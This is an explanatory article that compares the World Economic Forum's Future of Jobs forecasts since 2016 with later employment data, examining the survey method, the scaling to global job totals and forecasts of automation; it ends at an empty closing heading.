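# The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs forecasts compared with what happened

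## What has the World Economic Forum forecast since 2016?

The World Economic Forum (WEF), the Geneva-based international organisation that holds a meeting of political and business leaders in Davos each January, has published the Future of Jobs Report since 2016, now about every two years. Each edition draws on the Future of Jobs Survey, which asks senior executives of large employers, mostly heads of human resources, which jobs they expect to grow and which to shrink over roughly the next five years. The WEF then scales their answers up into counts of jobs in the wider economy. The sixth edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), came out on 3 December 2026. Based on employers' answers, it forecasts that the world will gain 217 million jobs and lose 128 million by 2032, a net gain of 89 million.

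The WEF has used its forecasts to urge action since the first edition, *The Future of Jobs* (2016), which it described as "a call to action" to employers, governments and educators. In the accompanying press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), Schwab warned that without urgent action governments would face ever-growing unemployment. *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) repeated the phrase "call to action" and cautioned that its findings were "not foregone conclusions". The WEF presumably hoped that its warnings would prompt retraining and so prevent some of the job losses, which makes the forecasts' accuracy hard to judge afterwards.

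Saadia Zahidi has been visibly involved in the series the longest. The World Economic Forum's official biography, *Saadia Zahidi*, credits Zahidi with founding and co-writing the reports. In 2016 Zahidi led the WEF's work on employment and gender, with Till Leopold as project lead and Vesselina Ratcheva as data analyst. In the preface to *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, Zahidi (2025) thanked a project team still led by Leopold. The Centre for the New Economy and Society, which produces the report, has since got a new head. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), published on 1 September 2026, still listed Sriram Gutta as head of engagement and operations, but Gutta spoke at the December launch as head of the Centre, according to Gibson (2026) in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*. Zahidi was on the WEF's managing board as of September.

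Adecco, ManpowerGroup and Mercer, which sell recruitment or human-resources services, supported the first survey in 2016. The payroll company ADP, the course provider Coursera, and the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn supplied data for the 2025 report.

### The six editions

*Jobs created* are the positions that the WEF estimates will be added by the end of the forecast window in occupations that employers expect to grow. *Jobs displaced* are the positions it estimates will be lost by then in occupations that employers expect to shrink. The *net change* is jobs created minus jobs displaced. The 2027 edition forecasts about 8 million more nurses and 11 million fewer cashiers, so those two occupations alone would give 8 million jobs created, 11 million displaced and a net change of minus 3 million.

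These figures do not count hires or dismissals. If a shop does not replace a cashier who retires, that counts as a displaced job, although nobody was fired. Hiring a replacement for a nurse who has left a hospital adds nothing to either total. Pavithran's Gulf News article, *Will your job survive the next 5 years?*, similarly notes that the figures are employers' expectations about employment levels, not vacancies or confirmed hiring plans.

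The last term is the *coverage base*, the number of workers in the occupations for which an edition has enough survey answers to make an estimate. A net gain of 50 million jobs is 10% of a base of 500 million workers, but only about 3% of a base of 1.5 billion. The WEF has not always published this number, so for some editions the table instead gives the population to which the estimate refers.

| Edition | Forecast window | Employers surveyed | Coverage base | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
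|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 371 | 15 economies with 1.86 billion workers (about 1.1 billion without China) | 2.0 million | 7.1 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 313 | Non-agricultural workers in large firms, worldwide | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | Nearly 300 | 15 industries in 26 economies | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
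| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 803 | 673 million workers | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | Over 1,000 | 1.18 billion workers | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |
| 2027 | 2027–2032 | Over 1,500 | About 1.5 billion workers (implied) | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million |

The net figure changes sign three times, turning positive in 2018, negative in 2023 and positive again in 2025. The last column is not a time series, because the WEF counted different workers each time, but people have read it as a record of employers' changing mood. When the 2020 edition appeared, the NZ Herald compared its 97 million and 85 million with the 133 million and 75 million of two years earlier and carried a remark that "the rate of job destruction has gone up".

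The first edition, from 2016, differs from the later ones. It covered 15 economies with 1.86 billion workers, but the WEF had no comparable job data for China, which had 770 million of those workers. For the other economies, it sorted workers into 19 broad "job families", such as sales or management, and published a net figure for only 12, which employed roughly 516 million people. Farming, the largest family with 264 million workers, had no net figure. The 2.0 million jobs created are the sum of the six families with a net gain (the press release rounds this up to 2.1 million), and the 7.1 million displaced are the sum of the six with a net loss. So gains in one job had already offset losses in another in the same family before the WEF added up the totals. This largely explains why the 2016 figures are so small. The displaced jobs come to about 1.4% of the workers in those 12 families, whereas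 the equivalent share in 2025 was 8%.

In 2018 the WEF changed its approach. It asked companies what share of their staff worked in growing and in shrinking roles, then applied the answers to large firms' share of non-agricultural employment worldwide. For the surveyed companies, which had about 15 million workers, the estimate was 1.74 million jobs gained and 0.98 million lost. The widely quoted global figures of 133 million jobs gained and 75 million lost were one result from what the WEF called "a range of estimates".

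The 2020 survey was smaller, covering nearly 300 companies with 8 million employees, according to the Russian petrochemicals company Sibur's *The labour market is harnessing the power of technology*. In the World Economic Forum's *Forecasts for labour market evolution in 2020-2025*, employers expected shrinking roles to fall by 6.4 percentage points as a share of their workforce and emerging roles to rise by only 5.7 points. Those answers alone suggest a slight net loss, and the forecast shows a net gain only after the Forum scaled them up.

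Since 2023, the World Economic Forum (WEF) has given enough information to express the net change in jobs as a percentage, which is a fairer comparison. *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* forecasts a net loss of 14 million jobs, or 2% of the 673 million it covers. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts a net gain of 7% on a base of 1.18 billion workers. In the 2025 report, the WEF warned that its conclusions covered only "selected segments of the global workforce" and should not be treated as comprehensive.

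In the key findings for 2027, the net gain of 89 million jobs is 6% of "today's total employment", which implies a base of about 1.5 billion. That base cannot include everyone who works, because the WEF puts the global workforce at more than three billion, and 89 million is less than 3% of that. Between the last two editions, the forecast net gain rose by 11 million jobs while the expected rate of growth fell slightly, so the larger base accounts for the entire increase.

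The World Economic Forum has also changed how it explains its job totals. In the 2020 edition, it tied both totals to a new division of labour between people and machines. In the 2023 preface, it said it was broadening the scope beyond technology to include the green transition, the wider economy and supply chains. Since then it has attributed job changes to "macrotrends", which are broad forces such as ageing populations or wider access to digital technology. AI is one of many. Euronews reported in *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) that AI's net effect on job numbers is close to zero in the 2027 edition.

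Employers have forecast about the same total of jobs created and jobs displaced three times in a row. This total, which the WEF calls churn, was 23% of the base in 2023 and 22% in 2025, and is about 23% in 2027 on the implied base. The balance between jobs created and jobs displaced has changed, and because both numbers are large, a fairly modest shift in either is enough to turn a net gain into a net loss, or the reverse.

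### Which jobs the WEF expected to grow and shrink

The WEF's most clearly recurring forecast is a decline in clerical work. In 2016 it expected 7.1 million jobs to be displaced, 4.8 million of them in office and administrative work, and blamed mobile internet, cloud computing and large-scale data analysis, among other things. Manufacturing was second, with 1.6 million. In 2023 the jobs forecast to decline fastest were secretarial and clerical ones such as bank tellers and cashiers, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World's *A quarter of jobs expected to change in next five years*. The 2025 list had cashiers and ticket clerks, administrative assistants and executive secretaries near the top. The 2027 edition forecasts a loss of 11 million cashier jobs and about 5 million jobs each for stock-keeping clerks and administrative assistants. The occupations have stayed largely the same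 over the decade, although the technologies the WEF blames have changed and now include AI and robots.

The forecasts predict growth in data and software work almost as consistently. In 2016, employers in almost every industry named data analysts as an emerging role, and computing and mathematical jobs were forecast to grow faster than any other job family, though by only 3.2% over five years. Data analysts and software developers were again among the growing roles in 2018. For 2020, the World Economic Forum's *The labour market outlook in the pandemic economy* pointed to data and AI, cloud computing, engineering, product development and green jobs. In 2023, the press release reposted as CICA's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* listed AI and machine-learning specialists as the fastest-growing job, ahead of sustainability specialists and business intelligence analysts. In 2025, big data specialists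 and financial technology engineers were forecast to grow fastest.

In the newest edition, AI specialists and process automation specialists are still among the fastest-growing jobs, but employers now expect the number of web developers to fall by 22% and the number of software testers by 16%. Gibson notes that both groups are closely related to a fast-growing one, full-stack engineers, who build the visible and the underlying parts of an application. Employers seem to be drawing finer distinctions between software jobs rather than turning against software work in general.

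A small occupation can double in size without adding many jobs, but news coverage often confuses fast growth with large growth. Even in 2016, the Forum forecast the largest absolute gain in business and financial operations, at 492,000 jobs, followed by management and then computing, at 405,000. In 2023 it forecast the largest gains in education, agriculture and digital commerce. In 2025 farmworkers led the forecast with 35 million more jobs, followed by occupations such as delivery drivers, construction workers and shop staff. In 2027 agricultural workers lead again with 12 million, followed by construction trades with 10 million and nurses with 8 million.

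Those 35 million farm jobs make up 45% of the net gain in the 2025 edition. The 2016 edition had no net figure for farming, and the 2018 estimate deliberately excluded it. Two years later the agricultural gain is about a third as large. The outlook for farming is unlikely to have changed that much between the surveys, but the WEF may have defined the occupation differently, since its name differs slightly between the two editions.

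Some other expectations have reversed. Graphic designers were a moderately growing occupation in 2023 but stood just outside the ten fastest-declining ones in 2025. The World Economic Forum suggested that this change might reflect what generative AI can now do. Shop salespeople went from one of the largest gains in 2025 to the list of declining roles in 2027. The sharpest reversal is in health care. In its 2016 press release, the World Economic Forum expected health care to suffer the greatest negative impact on jobs of any industry, and the report gave telemedicine as a reason. It acknowledged that many observers expected the opposite because populations were ageing. Nurses have been among the big gainers in the last two editions.

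## How do employers' answers become a global number of jobs?

To get its job totals, the WEF takes the percentage by which employers expect each occupation to grow or shrink and multiplies it by the number of people who do that work now. It gets the number of workers from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The same percentage change therefore moves the total far more for a very common job than for a rare one, however many employers expect it.

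### The calculation in the 2025 edition

The World Economic Forum describes the method in an appendix to the 2025 edition. Between May and September 2024, it collected 1,043 responses from companies with 14.1 million employees. Each respondent picked roles from a list and sorted them into four groups of up to five roles each: main roles that would grow, main roles that would shrink, main roles that would stay the same size, and small but strategically important roles that would grow. Respondents then estimated what share of their workforce each group made up, and how much the growing and shrinking groups would change by 2030.

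From the appendix's description, employers seem to give one percentage for a whole group of roles, not one for each role. If a retailer lists cashiers, ticket clerks and secretaries as shrinking, and expects the group to lose 20% of its jobs, the same 20% decline would count toward the average for each of the three roles. If so, the forecasts for individual roles are less specific than they look.

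For each role, the WEF averages the growth that some employers expect and the decline that others expect, counts "stable" as zero, and combines the answers according to how many employers gave each one. Leaving aside an adjustment for workforce shares, the calculation is roughly this:

*expected growth rate = (employers expecting growth × their average growth − employers expecting decline × their average decline) ÷ all employers who listed the role*

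*jobs gained or lost = expected growth rate × current employment*

Suppose 100 employers list welders. Sixty expect growth averaging 20%, thirty expect no change and ten expect a decline averaging 10%. The expected growth rate is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) ÷ 100, or 11%. If the world has 10 million welders, the forecast is for 1.1 million more. These are simple averages, so a company with 500 staff appears to count as much as one with 500,000. A company that employs welders but does not list them does not affect the result.

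Current employment figures are also estimates. The ILO data give the number of employees in about 40 broad occupational groups, while the WEF's roles are much narrower. The WEF matched the two with an adapted conversion table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but does not explain how it divided each group's workers among the roles within it.

The ILO dataset also has no breakdown by occupation for China. The WEF therefore scaled up the figures, assuming that China's labour market has the same structure as the rest of the world's. This raised the total from 2.18 billion employees to 2.76 billion, so the occupations of about a fifth of them are assumed. If China has a larger share of factory workers than other countries, for example, the WEF has given factory work too little weight.

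Finally, the WEF dropped every role with too few survey answers, which left the coverage base of 1.18 billion employees, or 43% of the 2.76 billion. In its chapter on the jobs outlook, the WEF calls the net gain of 78 million jobs "7% of today's total employment", but that percentage is correct only for the jobs it covered. The gain is just under 3% of all 2.76 billion employees.

The World Economic Forum's (WEF) 2027 survey is larger, covering employers with over 24 million workers in 28 industries, up from 22 industries two years earlier. The number of economies is still 55. The WEF again expresses the net gain as a percentage of current employment, so the basic multiplication has probably not changed. The size of an occupation matters a lot in this calculation. Only 24% of employers named growing working-age populations as a key trend, yet in the WEF's model that trend has the largest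 net effect, at 11.2 million jobs, presumably because those employers linked it to very common jobs.

### Checking the 2016 figures

For the 2016 edition, the World Economic Forum published both the growth rates and the number of workers, so readers can check the calculations. Office and administrative work had 96.9 million workers and an expected growth rate of −4.91%. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 4.76 million jobs, which matches the published figure. The same multiplication reproduces the published result for all ten job families that have a published rate.

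The WEF's label for the rates doesn't match how it used them. It calls them compound growth rates for 2015–2020, and an endnote defines such a rate as the average if employment had changed "at a steady rate". The appendix uses the term "compound annual growth rate". An annual rate should be applied five times over five years, but the WEF applied it once. The table shows how much difference this makes.

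| Job family | Workers (millions) | Published rate | Jobs if applied once, as published (millions) | Jobs if compounded over five years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | 96.9 | −4.91% | −4.8 | −21.6 |
| Manufacturing and production | 98.7 | −1.63% | −1.6 | −7.8 |
| Business and financial operations | 70.3 | +0.70% | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Computer and mathematical | 12.6 | +3.21% | +0.4 | +2.2 |
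| All 12 families with a net figure | 516 | | −5.1 | −22.8 |

The 4.91% decline that employers expected in office work is labelled as an annual rate. If the label is right, the famous loss of five million jobs covers only one of the five years. If it is wrong, 4.91% is the total decline. The WEF's own definition supports the annual reading, and so does a comparison with later editions. Compounding over the five years would put displaced jobs at about 6% of the workers counted, which is much closer than the published 1.4% to the 8% in the 2025 edition. This comparison is not proof, because the surveys differ in other ways too.

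Even if the figure is read as published, it is a poor guide to the whole labour market. The net loss of 5.1 million is about 0.5% of the 1,078 million workers in the 19 job families. The seven families without a net figure include farming, hospitality, transport, personal care and health practitioners, so the total leaves out most waiters, drivers and nurses. The WEF said it had few answers about personal care because large multinationals employ few people in those jobs.

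The WEF wrote in the appendix that it had calculated absolute numbers only "on an illustrative basis", to keep attention on which jobs would do better or worse than others. It nevertheless put the five million in the title of its press release.

### Who answers the survey

For the 2016 edition, the WEF targeted 2,450 companies, mostly the largest employers in each industry and country. In the first half of 2015, 371 of them, or 15%, responded. They gave 1,346 answers about particular occupations, an average of fewer than four for each of the roughly 350 occupations listed. The WEF mostly reported results for broad job families instead, and acknowledged that forecasts for rarely mentioned occupations were less reliable.

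For the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum distributed the questionnaire through its own network and through partners such as employers' federations, business schools and associations of personnel managers. It asked the partners to approach leading companies with at least 500 employees. The resulting sample is not random, and the appendix gives no response rate. The WEF thanks national partners in Serbia, Slovenia, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe, among others, but names none for the United States or China. It does not mention weighting the global averages by country, so an answer from Slovenia may count as much as one from the United States.

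The WEF acknowledges much of this. It says in the same appendix that small enterprises and the informal sector are "out of scope". In 2016 the WEF cited a World Bank estimate that roughly half the world's workers were small farmers or self-employed people such as street vendors. It urged caution about generalising from the survey, and hoped its data on trends would be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong".

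It also defended the focus on large companies, arguing that they often act as "anchors" for smaller ones because they buy from local suppliers and influence which skills other employers look for. That is plausible for a car maker and its suppliers, but less so for a village shop or a family farm. Managers of large companies may also have different expectations from other managers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that those at large firms expected AI to cut more jobs than those at smaller firms did. On that question at least, scaling up the answers of large companies would make the forecast for the whole economy too pessimistic.

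The 2025 appendix gives no margin of error for the job totals. The WEF publishes figures for a role only if they "meet statistical criteria", which it does not specify. A conventional margin of error would not help much, because it would show how far the average might vary between random samples, but not the effect of who received the questionnaire, how the WEF treated China, or how it divided the ILO's broad groups.

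### How farmworkers move the total

The largest contribution to the 2025 total, farmwork, shows how these weaknesses combine. The World Economic Forum estimates that there are now more than 200 million farmworkers, so the 35 million more it expects would be an increase of up to 17%. An occupation with one million workers would have to add 35 times its current workforce to contribute as many jobs. If farm employment stayed flat instead, the worldwide net gain would fall from 78 million to 43 million. If it shrank by 5%, the gain would be about 33 million.

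The evidence behind those 35 million jobs is thin. Few farmworkers work for a company with 500 staff. The companies that answered also disagreed with each other, since the WEF names green-transition trends as the largest drivers of both growth and decline in farm work. Agriculture's share of world employment has been falling for decades as countries have become richer, which also counts against the forecast. In the WEF's favour, its ILO data count only employees, not self-employed farmers. Paid farm work could therefore grow while total farm employment shrinks, for instance if companies bought family farms and hired people to run them. But the WEF does not make that argument. It attributes the growth mainly to investment in cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, and also to wider digital access and the rising cost of living.

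The forecast net gain in jobs rose by 11 million between the 2025 and 2027 editions. Excluding farming, it rose by 34 million, from 43 million to 77 million. The headline figure rose less because forecast growth in agricultural jobs fell to 12 million. Part of the 34 million increase is because the 2027 edition covers more workers.

### Why companies' plans do not add up to an economy

Even a perfect survey of every large company would not reliably forecast total employment. Suppose two supermarket chains each plan to hire 10% more staff by winning customers from the other. Both plans are reasonable, but they cannot both succeed, so adding them together predicts growth that will not happen. The same applies when companies compete for a limited number of nurses or engineers.

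A survey also reaches only companies that already exist. Some will close within five years, and few managers are likely to report plans to close. Other companies will open and hire people whom no respondent could have counted. Yotzov and colleagues note this gap in their own survey and add that US applications to start new businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level.

The WEF also did not ask executives about effects on demand elsewhere in the economy. If automatic checkouts let a supermarket cut its prices, customers can spend the savings on restaurants or holidays, and businesses that had not planned to grow may need more staff. The supermarket would correctly report needing fewer cashiers, with no way to count the jobs added elsewhere. These errors run in both directions, so it is hard to tell whether the WEF's totals are too high or too low.

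Company surveys can still follow the wider economy well. Yotzov and colleagues report that their survey measures are closely related to national statistics. But they used panels that central banks and a university had designed to represent firms across each country's economy. In the United States and Britain, staff recruited executives by telephone and confirmed their positions. The executives also answered about their own firms, whereas for the 2016 edition the WEF asked personnel chiefs to imagine how jobs in their whole industry would change.

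### How well employers predict their own staffing

The best evidence comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run with university economists since 2014. American executives give five possible levels of employment at their firm in a year's time, from lowest to highest, with the probability of each, and answer similar questions about sales. Because the same firms answer repeatedly, researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened.

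Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2019), in *Surveying Business Uncertainty*, used answers from about 1,750 firms and found that managers' forecasts helped predict their firms' growth. When one firm expected its sales to grow by 10 percentage points more than another did, its actual growth was about 6 points higher on average. Once the researchers corrected for noise in the answers, the relationship was close to one for one. The results for employment were similar and often clearer. They found little sign that managers were, on average, too optimistic or too pessimistic.

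This supports the WEF's basic idea that employers know something useful about their own future. Averaging over a thousand companies should also cancel out many individual mistakes, but it cannot cancel mistakes that companies share. Altig and colleagues found that managers tended to become too hopeful after recent good news and too gloomy after recent bad news, so many companies would likely make the same error at once in a boom or a recession.

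Managers were also far too confident. Their errors were on average four times as large as their stated probabilities implied. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2020) found the same overconfidence among managers of individual plants, whose ranges for sales growth were much narrower than the spread of actual outcomes. These managers were forecasting only about a year ahead. The WEF asks employers about the next five years and, as far as its appendix shows, records a single figure without a range, so employers cannot report how unsure they are.

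Forecasts about new technology may be harder still. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in New York and northern New Jersey each August and publishes the results on its blog, Liberty Street Economics. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports that about 13% of service firms using AI expected in 2024 to lay off workers because of it within six months. A year later, only 1% said they had done so in the previous six months, yet 13% again expected layoffs. In the next survey, 4% reported layoffs, according to *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

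The comparison is not exact. Firms looked six months ahead in one August and six months back in the next, so the two periods do not overlap, and many more firms were using AI by the later surveys. Layoffs are also only part of what the WEF counts as displaced jobs. Only one hiring forecast can be checked so far, and it was closer to what firms later reported than the layoff forecasts were. As with layoffs, a smaller share of firms reported acting than had expected to. In 2025 nearly a quarter of service firms planning to use AI expected to hire fewer people because of it, and in 2026 about 15% of those using it reported that they had.

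Yotzov and colleagues found a similar gap between experience and expectation. More than 90% of the executives they surveyed said that AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, but on average they expected it to cut jobs by 0.7% in the next three. American employees who answered the same question expected a rise of 0.5%. The executives may be right, because the technology is improving quickly, but the period they were asked about runs until about the end of 2028.

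## Did the forecasts come true?

No statistical office counts displaced jobs as the WEF defines them. Official figures show how the number of people working in an occupation changes from year to year, but not how many positions a new technology removed. Total employment also grows with the population and shrinks in recessions, and three of the forecast periods included the pandemic.

That leaves three things to compare with later data: total employment, employment in particular occupations, and answers to questions the WEF has asked more than once. The forecasts of net job totals are almost impossible to test. Employers predicted fairly well which occupations would grow or shrink, with some clear misses, but they expected automation to move much faster than it did.

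### Total employment

The 2016 edition forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020. By 2019, before the pandemic, this looked plainly wrong because world employment was growing by about 1%, or some 30 million jobs, a year. Unemployment was falling too. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs 2020* put the average rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 5% in late 2019, down from a peak of 8.5% after the financial crisis.

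Employment then fell during the pandemic. The ILO estimated in January 2021 that 114 million fewer people were in work in 2020 than in 2019, a drop equal to nearly four years of normal growth. A forecast of roughly flat employment to 2020 therefore looks quite good, but because of a pandemic that no employer had in mind when answering the survey in early 2015.

The 2018 edition forecast a net gain of 58 million jobs by 2022. World employment did rise between 2018 and 2022, but almost any forecast of growth would have got the direction right. The size of the gain is harder to judge because the forecast covers only large firms outside farming, and the WEF had to estimate how many people those firms employ. The area covered is also unclear, because the report refers to the global workforce, while the press release, the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025*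 (2018), refers to large firms in 20 economies.

The base year matters most for the 2020 edition, which forecast a net gain of 12 million jobs by 2025, because a count that starts in 2020 mostly measures the economic recovery. According to the World Economic Forum, world unemployment peaked at 6.6% in 2020 and had fallen to 4.9% by the time of the 2025 edition. In a labour force of more than 3.5 billion, that fall equals about 60 million jobs, five times the forecast gain. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* reports that world GDP per person shrank by 3.9% in 2020 and grew by 5.5% in 2021.

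Starting in 2019 removes most of that effect. The share of people working or looking for work is back to about its 2019 level in most groups of countries, so much of the growth since then reflects a larger population. The world has still gained more than 12 million jobs, but that takes very little growth. The ILO's latest projection, as reported by eTrade for all, is that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labour force, will be unemployed in 2026, which implies about 3.6 billion people in work. At 1% growth a year, the world would add 12 million jobs in about four months.

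The 2023 edition forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, which is still a year away. There is no sign of a general decline in employment so far. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) found that employment grew in line with the labour force in 2024. But the forecast covers only 673 million jobs, less than a fifth of the world's total, and their number could fall by 2% while overall employment rises. The 2025 edition forecast a large net gain from 2025 to 2030. The two forecast periods overlap by two years, but both forecasts could be right because they cover different sets of workers.

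### Employment by occupation

The forecasts for occupations are better to test because the WEF named particular kinds of work and said whether each would grow or shrink. The 2016 edition covered 15 economies, including the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every year about the jobs their staff do. The table compares the 2016 forecasts with rounded figures from that survey. It gives two versions of each forecast because the WEF labelled its rates as annual but applied them only once.

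| Job family | Forecast for 2015–2020, rate applied once | Forecast if the rate is annual | US jobs, May 2015 | US jobs, May 2019 | US change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative (without stock clerks) | −4.9% | −22% | 19.9 million | 19.5 million | about −2% |
| Manufacturing and production | −1.6% | −8% | 9.1 million | 9.2 million | about +1% |
| Computer and mathematical | +3.2% | +17% | 4.0 million | 4.6 million | about +14% |

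The table ends in 2019 to exclude the pandemic's effects. In the May 2020 figures, office and production jobs were both several percent lower than a year earlier, while computing jobs held steady.

Employers correctly predicted that computing jobs would grow and office jobs would shrink. They also predicted a fall in American production jobs, which didn't happen until the pandemic. Their forecasts of how much jobs would change were less accurate. Computing jobs grew by more than four times the published 3.2%, which is close to the 17% growth expected if the published figures are annual rates. But if they are annual rates, office jobs should have shrunk by more than a fifth, and they shrank very little. So the forecasts don't fit all three job families whether the figures are read as annual rates or as totals, at least in the United States.

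The first row excludes stock clerks because the Bureau changed its occupational codes. From May 2019, it counted about two million stock clerks under transport and warehouse work instead of office work. This change caused almost all of the fall in the unadjusted total for office jobs, from 21.8 million to 19.5 million in one year. Without the adjustment, office work would wrongly appear to have collapsed, and the WEF's forecast would seem too cautious.

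A chart in the 2020 edition of the WEF's Future of Jobs report shows that US occupations at high risk of automation lost nearly 2.6 million jobs between 2007 and 2018. Employment fell most steeply among computer operators, executive secretaries and typists, which supports the WEF's forecasts for clerical work. But the chart also includes bricklayers and drywall installers. American housebuilding was near the end of a boom in 2007 and collapsed soon afterwards, so those losses probably had little to do with automation.

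Of two occupations that the WEF has repeatedly expected to shrink, one has shrunk in the United States and the other has grown. The WEF listed bank tellers among the declining roles in 2018 and among the fastest-declining in 2023. As forecast, their number in the United States fell, from about 500,000 in 2015 to about 350,000 in 2023. The WEF also listed auditors as declining in 2018. Its *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) named both accountants and auditors, and both were among the fastest-declining roles again in 2025. Yet the number of American accountants and auditors rose from about 1.2 million in 2015 to about 1.4 million in 2023.

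Software has taken over routine tasks from both bank tellers and accountants, so employers had similar reasons to expect both occupations to shrink. The outcomes probably differed because, as the WEF noted in its 2018 edition, most automation affects particular tasks rather than whole jobs. Banks needed fewer tellers once customers could withdraw and transfer money without them, but accountants who spend less time on bookkeeping can give advice or take on more clients.

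In 2016 the World Economic Forum wrote that customer service roles would "become obsolete" because companies could monitor service quality through the mobile internet. Two years later it listed customer service workers among the growing roles. In the United States their number rose from about 2.6 million in 2015 to 2.9 million in 2019, so the second forecast was better.

In the 2016 survey, employers were probably right about AI. They expected it to reduce employment, but the WEF inferred from their answers that it would not advance enough by 2020 to have a widespread effect.

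### How much work machines do

The WEF's clearest miss was on the share of work done by machines. It has asked employers about this since 2018, so their forecasts can be compared with what employers reported later.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% mainly by technology, 30% by people and technology together | About a third each for people, technology and both together by 2030 |

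Transport Topics' *Machines to Handle More Than Half of Workplace Tasks by 2025* reports the WEF's forecast that machines would handle 52% of workplace tasks by 2025. The WEF claimed in the title of its 2018 press release that machines would overtake people by that year. In 2020 it said this finding still held, although employers now expected machines to handle 47%. It also announced that the workforce was "automating faster than expected", according to the copy of its 2020 press release in Scoop's *Recession and Automation Changes Our Future of Work* (2020).

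By the WEF's own numbers, automation in 2020 was behind the forecast pace. A steady rise from 29% of work in 2018 to 42% in 2022 would have put the machines' share at about 35% or 36% by 2020, but employers reported 33%. Employers were planning to automate faster, however. Just over 80% said they were speeding up the automation of work processes, and half said they were speeding up the automation of jobs.

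Employers had expected the share of work tasks done by machines to rise by 14 percentage points in five years. By 2023, about halfway through that period, it had risen by one point. Employers in 2023 forecast that it would reach 42% by 2027, the level that employers in 2018 had expected by 2022.

The World Economic Forum acknowledged the shortfall in the 2023 edition. It noted that employers had answered the 2020 survey during lockdowns and remote working, when expectations of automation were high. It also suggested that companies had used technology to help their staff ("augmentation") rather than replace them.

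The first explanation is only partly convincing, because employers were also too optimistic in 2018, before any lockdown. The second may be true, but the survey could not show it, because employers had to divide all work between people and machines. An accountant using better software might count as a person working, a machine working, or some of each.

The 2023 survey was much larger than the 2018 one and covered more countries. If the added respondents were less automated, they would have lowered the average. The WEF also changed its wording from hours of work in 2018 to business tasks in 2023. These differences could hide some real progress, but they are unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

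In 2025 the World Economic Forum added a third category, for tasks that people and technology do together. It reported that people did 47% of tasks mainly by themselves, technology did 22%, and the two together did 30%. The new category describes office work better, but it makes the figures not comparable with those from earlier years. Some of the work that employers used to assign to machines is now counted as shared, so the change from 34% to 22% is not a real fall in the machines' share. Counting half of the shared tasks as machine work raises that share to 37%, and counting all of them raises it to 52%, which was the 2018 forecast for 2025. The accuracy of the old forecasts therefore depends on how one divides the shared tasks.

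Other repeated questions are even less useful for testing the forecasts. In 2018, employers said that emerging roles made up 16% of their workforce and would reach 27% by 2022. In 2020, the figure was 7.8%. The two starting figures aren't comparable, because a different group of companies answered in 2020 and each survey asks employers afresh which roles are emerging, so a role that has become ordinary can drop out.

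Employers also estimate what share of the skills their workers need will change over the next few years. Their estimate was 42% in 2018, 40% in 2020, 44% in 2023, 39% in 2025 and 40% in the newest edition. These estimates have stayed about the same, but they don't measure how much the skills actually changed.

### Were 85 million jobs displaced?

The 2020 edition's estimate that 85 million jobs might be displaced by 2025 is probably the forecast most often called a failure. In a typical critique, the newsletter article *The AI Displacement Report Card* (DoDataThings, 2026) puts the actual figure for the United States at 200,000 to 300,000 and concludes that the WEF missed "by an order of magnitude at minimum".

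A loss of 300,000 jobs would be about 0.2% of American employment. The same share of the world's workers would be roughly 7 million, still far below the WEF's forecast of 85 million. But the American figure covers only jobs lost to AI, and counts of this kind usually rely on the reasons employers give for layoffs. The WEF's estimate covers jobs lost to machines of every kind, so jobs replaced by self-service checkouts or online booking forms count towards its total even if no AI is involved.

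A job can be displaced without a layoff. In the 2020 survey, companies planned to move 46% of displaced workers into growing roles. Applied to the global estimate of 85 million displaced jobs, that share is about 39 million. If every plan had worked out, none of those jobs would appear in a count of layoffs.

Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are also unreliable, as DoDataThings itself argues. New York State requires companies to give a reason when they report mass layoffs, and none of the 160 that had filed chose technological innovation. But the article also cites a survey in which 60% of hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs because it sounded better than admitting financial trouble. A count based on such statements could be too low or too high.

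According to the article, total US employment has risen by about 2.5% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is consistent with the WEF's forecast that more jobs would be created than displaced.

The WEF's press release partly caused the confusion by announcing that automation was "displacing 85 million jobs in next five years", which most readers would take to mean that 85 million people would lose their jobs. The slow pace of automation is a better argument against the forecast than the layoff figures. The WEF attributed the 85 million to machines taking over a larger share of work, but by 2023 employers reported that this share had barely changed. Clerical jobs may well have disappeared in large numbers anyway, but the main cause the WEF gave was far behind schedule. The same objection applies to the 97 million new jobs, which the WEF attributed to the same shift.

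### Who checks the forecasts?

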